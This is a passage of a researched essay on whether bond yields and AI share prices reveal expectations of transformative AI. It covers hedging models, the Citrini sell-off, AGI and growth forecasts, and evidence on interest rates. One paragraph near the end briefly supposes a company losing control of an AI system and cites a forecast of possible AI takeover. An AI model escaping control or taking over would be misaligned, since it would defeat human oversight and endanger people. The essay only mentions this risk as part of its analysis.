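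OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in October 2026. Investors now know roughly what others have paid for stakes in them, but those figures are harder to interpret than public share prices. Peterson explains that the buyers usually receive preferred shares, which carry protections that other shares lack, so applying their price to every share can overstate what the company is worth. Some investors also sell computing power to the companies they invest in, and may accept a high price because they expect to earn the money back as suppliers. A company not yet founded could also overtake both.

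### AI shares as insurance

Investors might pay a high price for AI shares to protect themselves against losing income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this idea. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen warns in a preface that one proposition, about whether households would try to stop AI development, is wrong, but the price calculations don't depend on it.

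In any year of the model, a sudden leap in AI may raise total consumption by 50%. The owners of private AI companies gain so much that the typical household's share of consumption halves, which leaves it consuming 25% less than before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Dividends from listed AI companies rise 3.2-fold, while those from other companies rise only 1.2-fold. Chen sets σ at 4, so the loss makes an extra dollar about 3.2 times as valuable to the household. AI shares therefore pay out most when the household most needs money, as fire insurance does. Even a small chance of such an event has a large effect on their price:

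| Annual chance of the leap | AI shares, price ÷ dividend | Other shares, price ÷ dividend | Ratio of the two | Ratio if 20% of leaps cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Extinction narrows the gap because insurance is useless to people who are no longer alive.

Almost all of this premium comes from the household's fear that its share of consumption will shrink. If the household instead kept its share and became 50% richer, an extra dollar would be worth only a fifth as much to it after the leap. With a 1% annual chance of the leap, AI shares would then trade at about 9.1 times dividends under Chen's formula, slightly below the 9.5 times they would trade at if no leap could happen and only 4% above other shares.

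The worried household would also value a safe dollar after the leap. With Chen's numbers, a 1% annual chance of the leap lowers the safe interest rate by about 2.4 percentage points. Worry about the leap can therefore cause both expensive AI shares and low bond yields, and neither would mean that investors doubt AI will transform the economy.

The household can insure itself this way only because it can buy listed shares, unlike the workers in Maresca's 2026 model, who can buy only bonds. It needs the insurance only because it cannot buy stakes in private AI companies. If it could, most of the premium would disappear.

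Nobody knows how much of the price of AI shares comes from this motive. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has gained about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which is broadly what the model predicts. But Chen acknowledges that part of the difference comes from faster earnings growth.

### Why shares in a new technology can rise and then fall

AI share prices could collapse even if investors had been rational and AI had succeeded. Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explained why in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). While a new technology is small, its success or failure hardly affects the wider economy. Investors who own many different shares can ignore most of the risk, so they accept a modest return. If the technology turns out to be good enough for the whole economy to adopt, everyone's income starts to depend on it. Owning many different shares no longer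 protects investors, so they demand a higher return, and share prices can fall.

Suppose investors expect a company with a new technology to pay a dividend of $1 next year and 3% more each year after that. While they can diversify the risk, they require a 6% return, so a share is worth $33. Good early results then raise the expected dividend to $1.50, which would make the share worth $50 at the same required return. But if the whole economy adopts the technology, investors will require 9% and the price will be only $25. If they think there is a 10% chance of economy-wide adoption, they will pay $47.50 today (0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $25).

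If the economy adopts the technology, the price falls by nearly half and the chart looks like a burst bubble, even though $47.50 was a fair price given what investors knew. People later remember the technologies that changed the economy and forget the ones that stayed small, so they keep seeing this pattern and conclude that investors should have seen the fall coming. Pástor and Veronesi found support for their model in American railway shares before 1861 and internet shares around 2000.

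Sharp falls in AI shares, like Nvidia's in November 2026, are compatible both with a growing belief that AI will matter and with ordinary disappointment. In Caballero's model, investors are too optimistic, but if they realise this late enough, share prices fall while the data centres they paid for remain.

### The sell-off after the Citrini essay

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* was published on Sunday 22 February 2026 and appeared to move the stock market that month. It is a fictional memo from June 2028, which Citrini called "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, AI exceeds expectations, and companies replace office workers and spend the savings on more AI. The workers spend less, so businesses that sell to them lose revenue and cut jobs too. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its October 2026 peak even though Nvidia is still reporting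 record revenue. The ten-year Treasury yield drops from 4.3% to 3.2%. An investor who found this scenario convincing would expect very capable AI to lower both share prices and interest rates.

The S&P 500 fell by 1% the next day. IBM lost 13.1% and American Express 7.2%, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil*, while Nvidia rose slightly. In *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, Small (2026) linked the falls to the essay, writing that many of the shares it named had tanked.

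But much else had happened that weekend. Choe's Associated Press report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026), began with President Trump's decision that Saturday to raise a new worldwide tariff from 10% to 15%, and did not mention the essay. Choe attributed falls in cybersecurity shares to a new Anthropic tool that looks for security flaws in software. Trading Economics linked IBM's fall to Anthropic's new coding tools, and Guilfoyle (2026), in *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*, also thought the explanation went beyond the essay.

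Investors had for some time been selling shares in companies that AI might harm. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% for that reason on 12 February, ten days before Citrini's essay appeared. That was a bigger fall than the one the essay supposedly caused. Fortune (2026) quoted the Financial Times as describing an expensive market "looking for an excuse to fall".

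The fall in American Express's share price is the best evidence that the essay had some effect. Neither a tariff nor a coding tool is an obvious reason to sell shares in a credit-card company, but the essay predicted that American Express would suffer more than other card companies because its customers would lose their jobs and AI agents would find cheaper ways to pay. Trading Economics attributed the fall to research about AI-driven job losses.

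If the essay did move prices, it did so without presenting new data. Investors who had already thought carefully about mass unemployment among office workers would have had little reason to sell. Some sellers may not have considered it before, and others may have sold because they expected everyone else to. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which thousands of listeners took for news. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days.

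The fall was small given how severe the scenario was. If the essay caused all of it, and investors believed they would lose 38% in the scenario, they raised their estimate of its probability by less than three percentage points. The scenario was also set only two years ahead, and investors reacted mainly by selling shares in companies whose profits it threatened. People can revise their view of American Express's profits in 2028 without having any opinion about economic growth in 2045, which the price of a 30-year bond would need to reflect.

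## The view that short AI timelines and calm markets can both be right

An investor can be sure that AI will match skilled professionals by 2028 and still find today's bond yields reasonable. Asset prices depend on how much people will consume, what companies will earn and whether people will survive. AI capabilities affect prices only by changing these. For example, the investor might expect human-level AI in 2028 but growth of only 3% a year for the following decade, because companies will be slow to adopt it. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, this investor would require a real yield just one percentage point higher than someone who expects growth of 2%.

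So AI researchers and bond traders may not disagree. A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI will be able to do something, and an economic timeline is a forecast of when output or incomes will change. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026, "Time Until What?") distinguishes between the time until a system with particular abilities exists, the time until AI has some impact on the physical world, and the time until humans can no longer change the outcome.

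### What current forecasts are about

The leaders of AI companies mostly forecast capabilities. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In November 2026 he gave minimal AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

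Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which a system could do without raising anyone's income.

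After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither defined AGI. If they are right in some sense of the term, AGI already coexists with ten-year real yields of about 2.9%.

Surveys often leave out economic effects deliberately. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and told them, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Forecasters on the website Metaculus predict when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting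 site, lists the criteria, which include a two-hour conversation in which human judges try to expose the machine. The criteria do not require anyone to use the system for work. The Metaculus estimate was October 2033 in autumn 2025 (Barnett 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised*) and September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, comes closer to an economic forecast because its definition of AGI includes a price. The system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that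 most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and that if they did, they would probably agree by 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Halperin, separates capability from growth most clearly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public to forecast American economic growth, both overall and under three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and can control robots in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave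 this scenario a 14% chance on average.

| Who, and when | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people perform | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | A general AI system that passes a set of tests | September 2032 (median) |
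| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 (median, if before 2100) |
| Economists, winter 2025–26 | US growth in 2045–2049 | 2.5% a year (median); 3.5% after rapid AI progress |
| Superforecasters, winter 2025–26 | The same | 2.5%; 4.0% after rapid AI progress |
| AI experts, winter 2025–26 | The same | 3.0%; 5.3% after rapid AI progress |

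The forecast dates for AGI span more than twenty years, partly because the definitions differ. The growth forecasts are much closer together, and even the highest median is less than a fifth of the 30% a year that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, another LEAP survey, found that forecasters expected rapid progress to double growth in advanced economies, which would still leave it below 10% a year.

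### Why capable AI might not bring explosive growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) summarises the written reasons that economists in the survey gave for their forecasts. Some pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers had been in wide use for decades before productivity improved. Others expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy. The economists also cited the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories, the drag on growth from an ageing population, and the fact that no developed economy has ever sustained growth of 10% or more. Karger and colleagues had reminded respondents that regulation and social norms could delay the use of AI.

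Tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can raise output, however cheap everything else becomes. Suppose AI does 60% of the work that goes into every product at almost no cost, and people must do the other 40%. The same workforce can then produce 2.5 times as much (1 ÷ 0.4). This adds about 4.7% a year to growth if the economy takes 20 years to reorganise, or about 20% a year if it takes five. Either way, the extra growth then stops unless AI learns to do some of the remaining work.

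Slow adoption alone cannot explain the economists' answers. In the rapid scenario the AI exists by 2030, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% fifteen to twenty years later, when much of the delay should be over. The economists might expect growth to surge in the 2030s and then fade, which the survey would have missed because it asked only about the five years before 2030 and the five before 2050. A simpler explanation is that most of them think there is a limit to how much growth even very capable AI can produce.

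The difference between a delay and a limit matters a great deal for bonds. Suppose everyone is certain that human-level AI will arrive at the end of 2028. Growth stays at 2% during a delay and then jumps to a higher rate for good. With σ at 1, each extra point of growth, averaged over the bond's life, adds one point to its yield. For bonds bought at the end of 2026, the extra yield in percentage points is:

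| Delay after human-level AI | Ten-year bond, growth reaches 30% | 30-year bond, growth reaches 30% | Ten-year bond, growth reaches 5% | 30-year bond, growth reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17 | 24 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 0 | 17 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 20 years | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0.8 |

If explosive growth came after a ten-year delay, it would raise the yield on the 30-year bond but not on the ten-year bond. To reconcile human-level AI in 2028 with calm 30-year yields, an investor therefore has to expect a delay of nearly three decades, a limit on growth, or at least a good chance of one or the other. The effect of that uncertainty is easy to underestimate. An investor who thought explosive growth after a ten-year delay was only 50% likely would want about 2.3 extra percentage points on the 30-year bond, not much more than one who was certain of 5% growth.

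### The case against a long lag

The economists' historical examples may be misleading, because factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use electric motors. AI that could do any office job could also help a company adopt AI by rewriting its software, redesigning its procedures and designing robots for the physical work. Getting planning permission, building facilities and earning customers' trust would still take years, but they seem unlikely to take thirty.

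AI that does research could also remove the limit on growth. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That gain would probably be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas. If it did, better technology would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more computers and robots, which would produce still better technology. Philip Trammell, a co-author of the survey, and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which this feedback makes growth accelerate indefinitely. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour.

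AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. After seeing this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. By this they mean a system that a company would rather rely on than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

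METR's estimate is strong evidence that AI can speed up research, but an AI company is an unusually easy place to do it. The work is mostly software, the staff know the tools better than anyone, and no regulator has to approve each experiment. A hospital or a building firm has none of these advantages. The estimate therefore supports short capability timelines much more than a short lag in adoption.

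The survey has weaknesses of its own. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed it, and it closed in February 2026, before METR's estimate. Experts also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. In the rapid scenario, the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 9.3%, and a few experts forecast growth well above 10%. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of how soon it would arrive. Two people with the same AI timeline can therefore want very different yields on a 30-year bond.

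### How far capability and growth separated in 2026

In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI helped to prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median estimate. The hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and a computer checked the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several other results from the same ten days.

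Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the companies had already reached $100 billion in July. But Todd had agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and in October 2026 he wrote that such effects had not appeared.

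These facts are compatible. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to GDP, which measures the market value of goods and services. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.1% of world output and would have to grow a hundredfold to reach 10%, though users may gain much more than they pay. US economic growth averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, and a few tenths of a point from AI would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

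So AI can be decades ahead of researchers' expectations in one field while the economy carries on much as before. Mathematics is an extreme case, though, since a proof needs no factory, licence or customer. We also can't tell much from the year about how long the gap can last, because the most impressive results are only weeks or months old. Todd, who takes short timelines seriously, made the same successful prediction about GDP as forecasters who expected slower progress, so we can't tell from it which of them is right about 2035.

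### Which AI forecasts the market argument leaves untouched

Halperin largely conceded this point when he told the Mercatus Center that growth of 5%, faster than America grew even in the late 1990s, would be hard to detect in interest rates. By that standard, bond yields cannot rule out the 5.3% growth that the median AI expert expects after rapid progress.

Bond yields are even less informative about the AI experts' overall forecast of 3.0% growth in the late 2040s. Government agencies and private forecasters typically assume long-run growth of 1.7%. With σ at 1, investors who adopted the AI experts' forecast would require yields at most about 1.3 percentage points higher than investors who assumed 1.7%. Nobody can estimate to within 1.3 points what yields would be without AI, so an observer could not tell which group was setting bond prices.

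The market argument therefore doesn't count against the forecasts by Legg and Hassabis or those on Metaculus and LEAP, because none of them includes a date for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth a 50% chance, but most of the period they consider falls after 2056, when a 30-year bond bought today will mature. The argument does count against anyone who is confident that 30% growth will follow within a few years of human-level AI.

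Slow adoption is also no reason to expect a catastrophe to be delayed, because a company could lose control of an AI system before selling it to anyone. Mowshowitz says that Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who once wrote about betting against 30-year bonds, now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. A takeover might not kill everyone, but people who expect extinction soon cannot explain low yields by slow adoption, though they can argue that the probability of extinction is low. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years adds only about one percentage point to the ten-year yield.

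## Whether real interest rates rise with expected growth and with the risk of death

All estimates so far of how much transformative AI would raise bond yields assume that real interest rates rise with expected growth and with the risk of death. Economists can test the first assumption against decades of data, though they disagree about the results. They have some evidence on how the risk of death affects saving, but almost none on how it affects interest rates.

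### Inflation-linked bonds and later growth

In their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues compared the real yield on inflation-linked government bonds with the issuing country's average economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Their data begin in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States, and the Canadian and Australian bonds appear only in the ten-year comparison. Higher yields were generally followed by faster growth.

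The ten-year chart has about 80 points, but they cover far fewer separate periods. The decade that began in 2000 shares nine years with the one that began in 2001, so neighbouring points reflect almost the same data. Up to 2022, the four countries together had only ten full decades that did not overlap within a country, and many of those covered the same years in different countries. The 20-year chart has one full non-overlapping period each for Britain and the United States.

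Chow and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and ran no formal tests. They also note that populations were ageing and growing more slowly during these years. These changes could have lowered both economic growth and interest rates, even if neither affected the other.

They then used a line fitted to the data to turn yields into growth forecasts, while warning that this took the results "far too seriously". The American ten-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and the British yield of −0.2% implied 0.7%. The same line would turn the recent American yield of about 2.9% into a growth forecast of roughly 4%, more than twice the usual long-run forecast of 1.7%. Yields seem more likely to have risen for other reasons than because bond investors expect a boom that few forecasters foresee. If so, the line is a poor guide even to ordinary growth.

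The essay also used nominal interest rates, which are available for 39 OECD countries as far back as 1954. Ten-year nominal rates were higher where nominal GDP grew faster over the next ten years. This is much weaker evidence, as Chow and colleagues say, because inflation raises both numbers. Suppose two countries both have 2% real growth and a 2% real interest rate, but inflation is 2% in one and 10% in the other. Nominal growth and nominal rates would both be about 4% in the first country and 12% in the second. A line drawn through the two countries on a chart would slope upwards even though their real rates and real growth are identical.

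### Expected growth in 89 countries

Investors can act only on the growth they expect, so the paper by Chow and colleagues uses forecasts made at the time. These come from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters, and cover 89 countries since the 1990s. Each forecast is for growth or inflation over the following ten years. For 14 countries, the paper measures ten-year real interest rates using the yields on inflation-linked bonds. For a larger group, it subtracts the inflation that forecasters expected from the nominal yield.

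The regressions estimate β in the equation

r = α + β × expected growth

where β is the number of percentage points by which the real rate rises for each extra point of expected growth. If the Ramsey rule held exactly and nothing else interfered, β would equal σ. Chow and colleagues trust the regressions on changes more than those on levels, because errors in measuring a country's real rate partly cancel when they compare it with its own past. The table gives the estimates from the November 2023 version, with standard errors in brackets:

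| What the regression compares | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Nominal minus forecast inflation, GDP growth | Nominal minus forecast inflation, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.04) |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.99 (0.26) | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.42 (0.12) | 0.23 (0.09) |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 (0.15) | 0.44 (0.15) | 0.33 (0.16) | 0.28 (0.15) |
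| Changes over five years | 0.40 (0.18) | 0.63 (0.14) | 0.89 (0.22) | 0.82 (0.21) |

All sixteen estimates are positive, and fifteen are statistically significant at the 5% level. The twelve estimates based on changes average 0.53, so an extra percentage point of expected growth goes with a real interest rate about half a point higher. That is roughly half the effect in the model Chow and colleagues use for AI, where σ is 1. Individual estimates are imprecise. For example, the estimate for five-year changes in GDP growth is 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.75.

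Changes in expected growth explain only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real interest rates. One reason is that long-run growth forecasts barely change. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that forecasts of American productivity growth over the next ten years stayed between 1.3% and 2.5% for three decades. With a β of 0.53, moving across that whole range would change the real interest rate by about 0.6 percentage points. By comparison, the average yield on long-term TIPS rose by 2.8 percentage points between 2021 and 2025.

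Chow and colleagues' adjustment for default risk seems too large. Part of the yield on a risky government's bonds compensates lenders for possible default, and they estimate that part from the price of credit default swaps, which insure against default. They assume that lenders recover 60% of their money after a default. If the insurance costs 1% a year, their formula gives a default probability of about 2.5% a year, and they subtract the full 2.5 points from the yield. But a lender who would lose only 40% in a default needs only about one point of compensation.

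Countries in trouble tend to have both expensive default insurance and poor growth prospects. Subtracting too much for default risk therefore makes their real rates look low just when expected growth is low, which would create a positive link even if none existed. Chow and colleagues report that the results are still positive and significant when they subtract only the price of the insurance, so the larger deduction cannot explain the whole finding. But they also say the finding depends on making some adjustment for default risk.

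None of these regressions shows that higher expected growth causes higher interest rates. A financial crisis, for instance, can lower both by making forecasters gloomier and sending investors into safe bonds. Chow and colleagues planned to address this by using announcements of valuable patents as a source of good news about growth. In the November 2023 version of their paper, that section contains only a short introduction and the words "In progress". Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version as finding that real rates are positively correlated with both expected and actual growth.

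### Why other studies find a weak or negative link

Andrews and Farboodi list several earlier studies that instead found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates, including Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Borio and colleagues (2017), Lunsford and West (2019) and Rogoff and colleagues (2024). Lunsford and West, for example, studied American data, mostly from 1890 to 2016, and did not find that real rates were higher when productivity grew faster. Andrews and Farboodi point out that these studies used shorter-term interest rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both.

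Hamilton and colleagues studied the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other overnight and which the Federal Reserve controls. Over a year or two, this rate can be high because the Fed is slowing the economy. Suppose the Fed raises the real rate from 1% to 5% for two years, and growth falls from 2% to zero. If investors expected this to last two years, the ten-year real yield would rise only to about 1.8%. Growth over the decade would still average at least 1.6%. Monetary policy therefore affects long-term yields less than short-term rates, but it still affects them.

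The other difference is how researchers estimate expected inflation. Most bonds in the historical record are nominal, and surveys of expected inflation are fairly recent, so studies of long periods usually predict inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues give the example of September 2023. US inflation over the previous year was 3.7% and falling quickly, and professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. A real rate based on past inflation would have been one percentage point too low. With a β of about 0.5, that error is as large as the effect of two extra percentage points of growth.

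Random errors of this kind would weaken a positive relationship but would not make it negative unless they were correlated with growth. In 2023, for example, the economy grew strongly while inflation fell, so a measure based on past inflation understated the real rate. Errors in the other direction must have happened too, and it isn't clear which were more common over a century.

Rogoff and colleagues studied long-term rates over seven centuries, so the horizon cannot explain their result. Default risk might explain part of it. Chow and colleagues note that estimates by Paul Schmelzing, one of Rogoff's co-authors, show real rates rising sharply during the Napoleonic wars, and they suspect that lenders feared that governments would not repay.

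These are good reasons to prefer inflation-linked bonds and forecasts where they exist. But the older studies cover depressions, wars and several monetary systems, while the newer data cover only about thirty years, and interest rates and growth both drifted down for much of that time. Christensen and Rudebusch also found that the fall in long-term real yields between the late 1990s and 2019 was concentrated around Federal Reserve meetings, which growth alone does not explain. The best guess is that long-term real rates rise with expected growth, by perhaps half a percentage point for each point of growth, and that other influences matter more in ordinary times.

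### Extending the relationship to 30% growth

Growth in the countries studied mostly lay between 0% and 10% a year over long periods, so 30% is about three times the top of that range. If the relationship stayed a straight line, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add 28β points to the real interest rate:

| Estimate of β | Rise in the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0.19 (the lowest in the table above) | 5 points |
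| 0.53 (average of the estimates based on changes) | 15 points |
| 0.99 (the highest) | 28 points |

Even the lowest estimate would take the real rate above the 5% maximum in the data Chow and colleagues used for their essay. For someone certain of explosive growth, the sign of β therefore matters much more than its exact size. If β were zero or negative, as some older studies suggest, even a very large rise in expected growth would not raise interest rates.

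Chow and colleagues warn that the relationship may not be linear for a change this large. For example, suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will be 30% a year for the next decade and otherwise expect 2%. Average expected growth is then 4.8%, so a linear relationship with a β of 1 would raise the ten-year yield by 2.8 points. But a bond buyer with a σ of 1 still has a 90% chance of valuing the money as much as if 2% growth were certain. The bond therefore loses only about 9% of its value, and its yield rises by about one point. A line estimated from small, widely shared changes in expectations would overstate the effect of this small chance of explosive growth by a factor of nearly three.

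A coefficient estimated from individual countries may understate the effect of a worldwide boom on interest rates. A country that expects a boom can borrow from abroad, which limits the rise in its own interest rate. If AI made the whole world grow faster, there would be no outside lenders to limit the rise.

The most serious difficulty is that the people buying bonds might not share in the growth from AI. In most of the countries and years in these data, wages grew roughly in line with output, so bond buyers could expect a share of any growth. Models in which AI lowers interest rates drop that assumption, and regressions on past growth can't show what would happen if it failed. China's government controlled bank interest rates for most of the country's long boom, which would otherwise seem to be the best test near the top of the range of growth rates.

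The data support, with some confidence, the fairly weak claim that long-term real rates would probably be far above today's if most savers firmly expected to share in growth of 30%. But they don't justify inferring a probability of transformative AI from a particular yield.

### Life expectancy and saving

Most of the evidence on the risk of death comes from people whose own life expectancy changed. Chow and colleagues summarise several studies of whether people who expect to die sooner save less or invest less in their skills.

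Two studies come from Malawi. Baranov and Kohler studied the arrival of a new AIDS therapy that greatly increased life expectancy. The therapy reached some places earlier than others, so Baranov and Kohler could compare changes in behaviour across areas and over time. Where it became available, people saved more and spent more on education. But treatment also keeps people well enough to work, so they may have saved more because they earned more rather than because they expected to live longer.

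The other study, by Ciancio and colleagues, avoids this problem. Many people in Malawi underestimated how long they would live. When the researchers gave some of them more accurate information, which didn't change anyone's health, they invested more in farming and livestock. This is the cleanest evidence that expecting to live longer makes people put more aside for the future. However, Chow and colleagues give only the direction of these effects, not their size, which would matter a great deal for interest rates.

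Oster and colleagues studied Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who learned later. This is a very large effect, but education is only one way to invest in the future. The disease also damages the mind and body for years before death, so a degree would bring fewer years of higher earnings even if life expectancy stayed the same.

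In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953, which raised women's life expectancy. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found that each extra year of life expectancy increased years of education by 3%. Using American survey data, Heimer and colleagues similarly found that people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, even after allowing for income, cognitive ability and willingness to take risks.

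### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

The closest historical parallel to fear of extinction is the Cold War fear of nuclear war, which threatened everyone at once. Chow and colleagues give two contradictory accounts of research on how that fear affected saving. In their essay, they write that people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less. In the November 2023 version of their academic paper, they write that people who perceived a higher risk had a higher savings rate, and cite Russett and Slemrod's analysis of a survey of 431 Americans. The essay appears to be right, because Russett and Slemrod's article is titled *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

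The paper also reports positive correlations between the American private saving rate and measures of nuclear danger during the Cold War. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when it judges the danger to be greater. The positive correlation with the clock may be the same mistake, since more minutes to midnight means less danger. In a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, Slemrod found that people tended to save less where fear of nuclear war was more common. This evidence was only suggestive, because countries differ in many ways that affect saving and 19 countries are too few to separate those influences.

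Even a reliable result about nuclear war would be hard to apply to extinction, because people might survive the war. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of war within ten years. If war would certainly kill them, a dollar saved for that date is worth 10% less to them. If they would survive on a fifth of their normal income and σ is 1, a dollar after the war is worth five times as much as usual, so on average saving becomes 40% more valuable, provided their savings survive too. The two effects cancel if they expect a one in five chance of surviving the war. Fear of a terrible war can therefore raise or lower saving, whereas fear of extinction can only lower it. Andrews and Farboodi also distinguish extinction from disasters that leave people poorer, which can reduce safe interest rates.

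### From individual saving to market interest rates

Chow and colleagues accept that even if people save less when they expect to die sooner, interest rates across the economy need not rise. A farmer in Malawi who stops saving has no effect on the yield of a government bond, because millions of other people are still willing to lend. The studies measure how much someone saves at a given interest rate. Predicting how far the rate would move if everyone saved less also requires knowing how much companies would cut their borrowing as it rose, and how many people would then decide to save after all.

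Extinction also differs from an individual death because it leaves no heirs. Someone who learns that they have five years to live may keep saving for their children. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin made this exception to the claim that people who expect to die have no reason to save. Studies of individuals may therefore understate how much saving would fall if people expected extinction.

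Another problem is that the economy could adjust without an immediate rise in interest rates. The academic paper assumes for simplicity that people cannot change their total consumption from one year to the next. In reality they could consume more now by building fewer factories and houses. If the real rate is 3%, with ρ at 1%, growth at 2% and σ at 1, a new 5% annual risk of extinction would raise ρ to about 6%. The Ramsey rule would still hold at a real rate of 3% if people spent heavily now and planned for consumption to fall by 3% a year. As buildings and machines wore out, capital would become scarcer, and its return and interest rates would rise. Long-term yields would rise in anticipation, but at first by less than five percentage points.

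Chow and colleagues searched for studies of existential risk and real interest rates and found "essentially zero existing empirical evidence", so the size of the effect is unsettled. Nobody has a reliable record of how extinction risk has changed over time, so there is nothing to compare with bond yields. The claim that markets would react to a growing danger from AI therefore rests on theory and on studies of individual behaviour, whereas the claim that rates rise with expected growth has at least some support from interest rate data.

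## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

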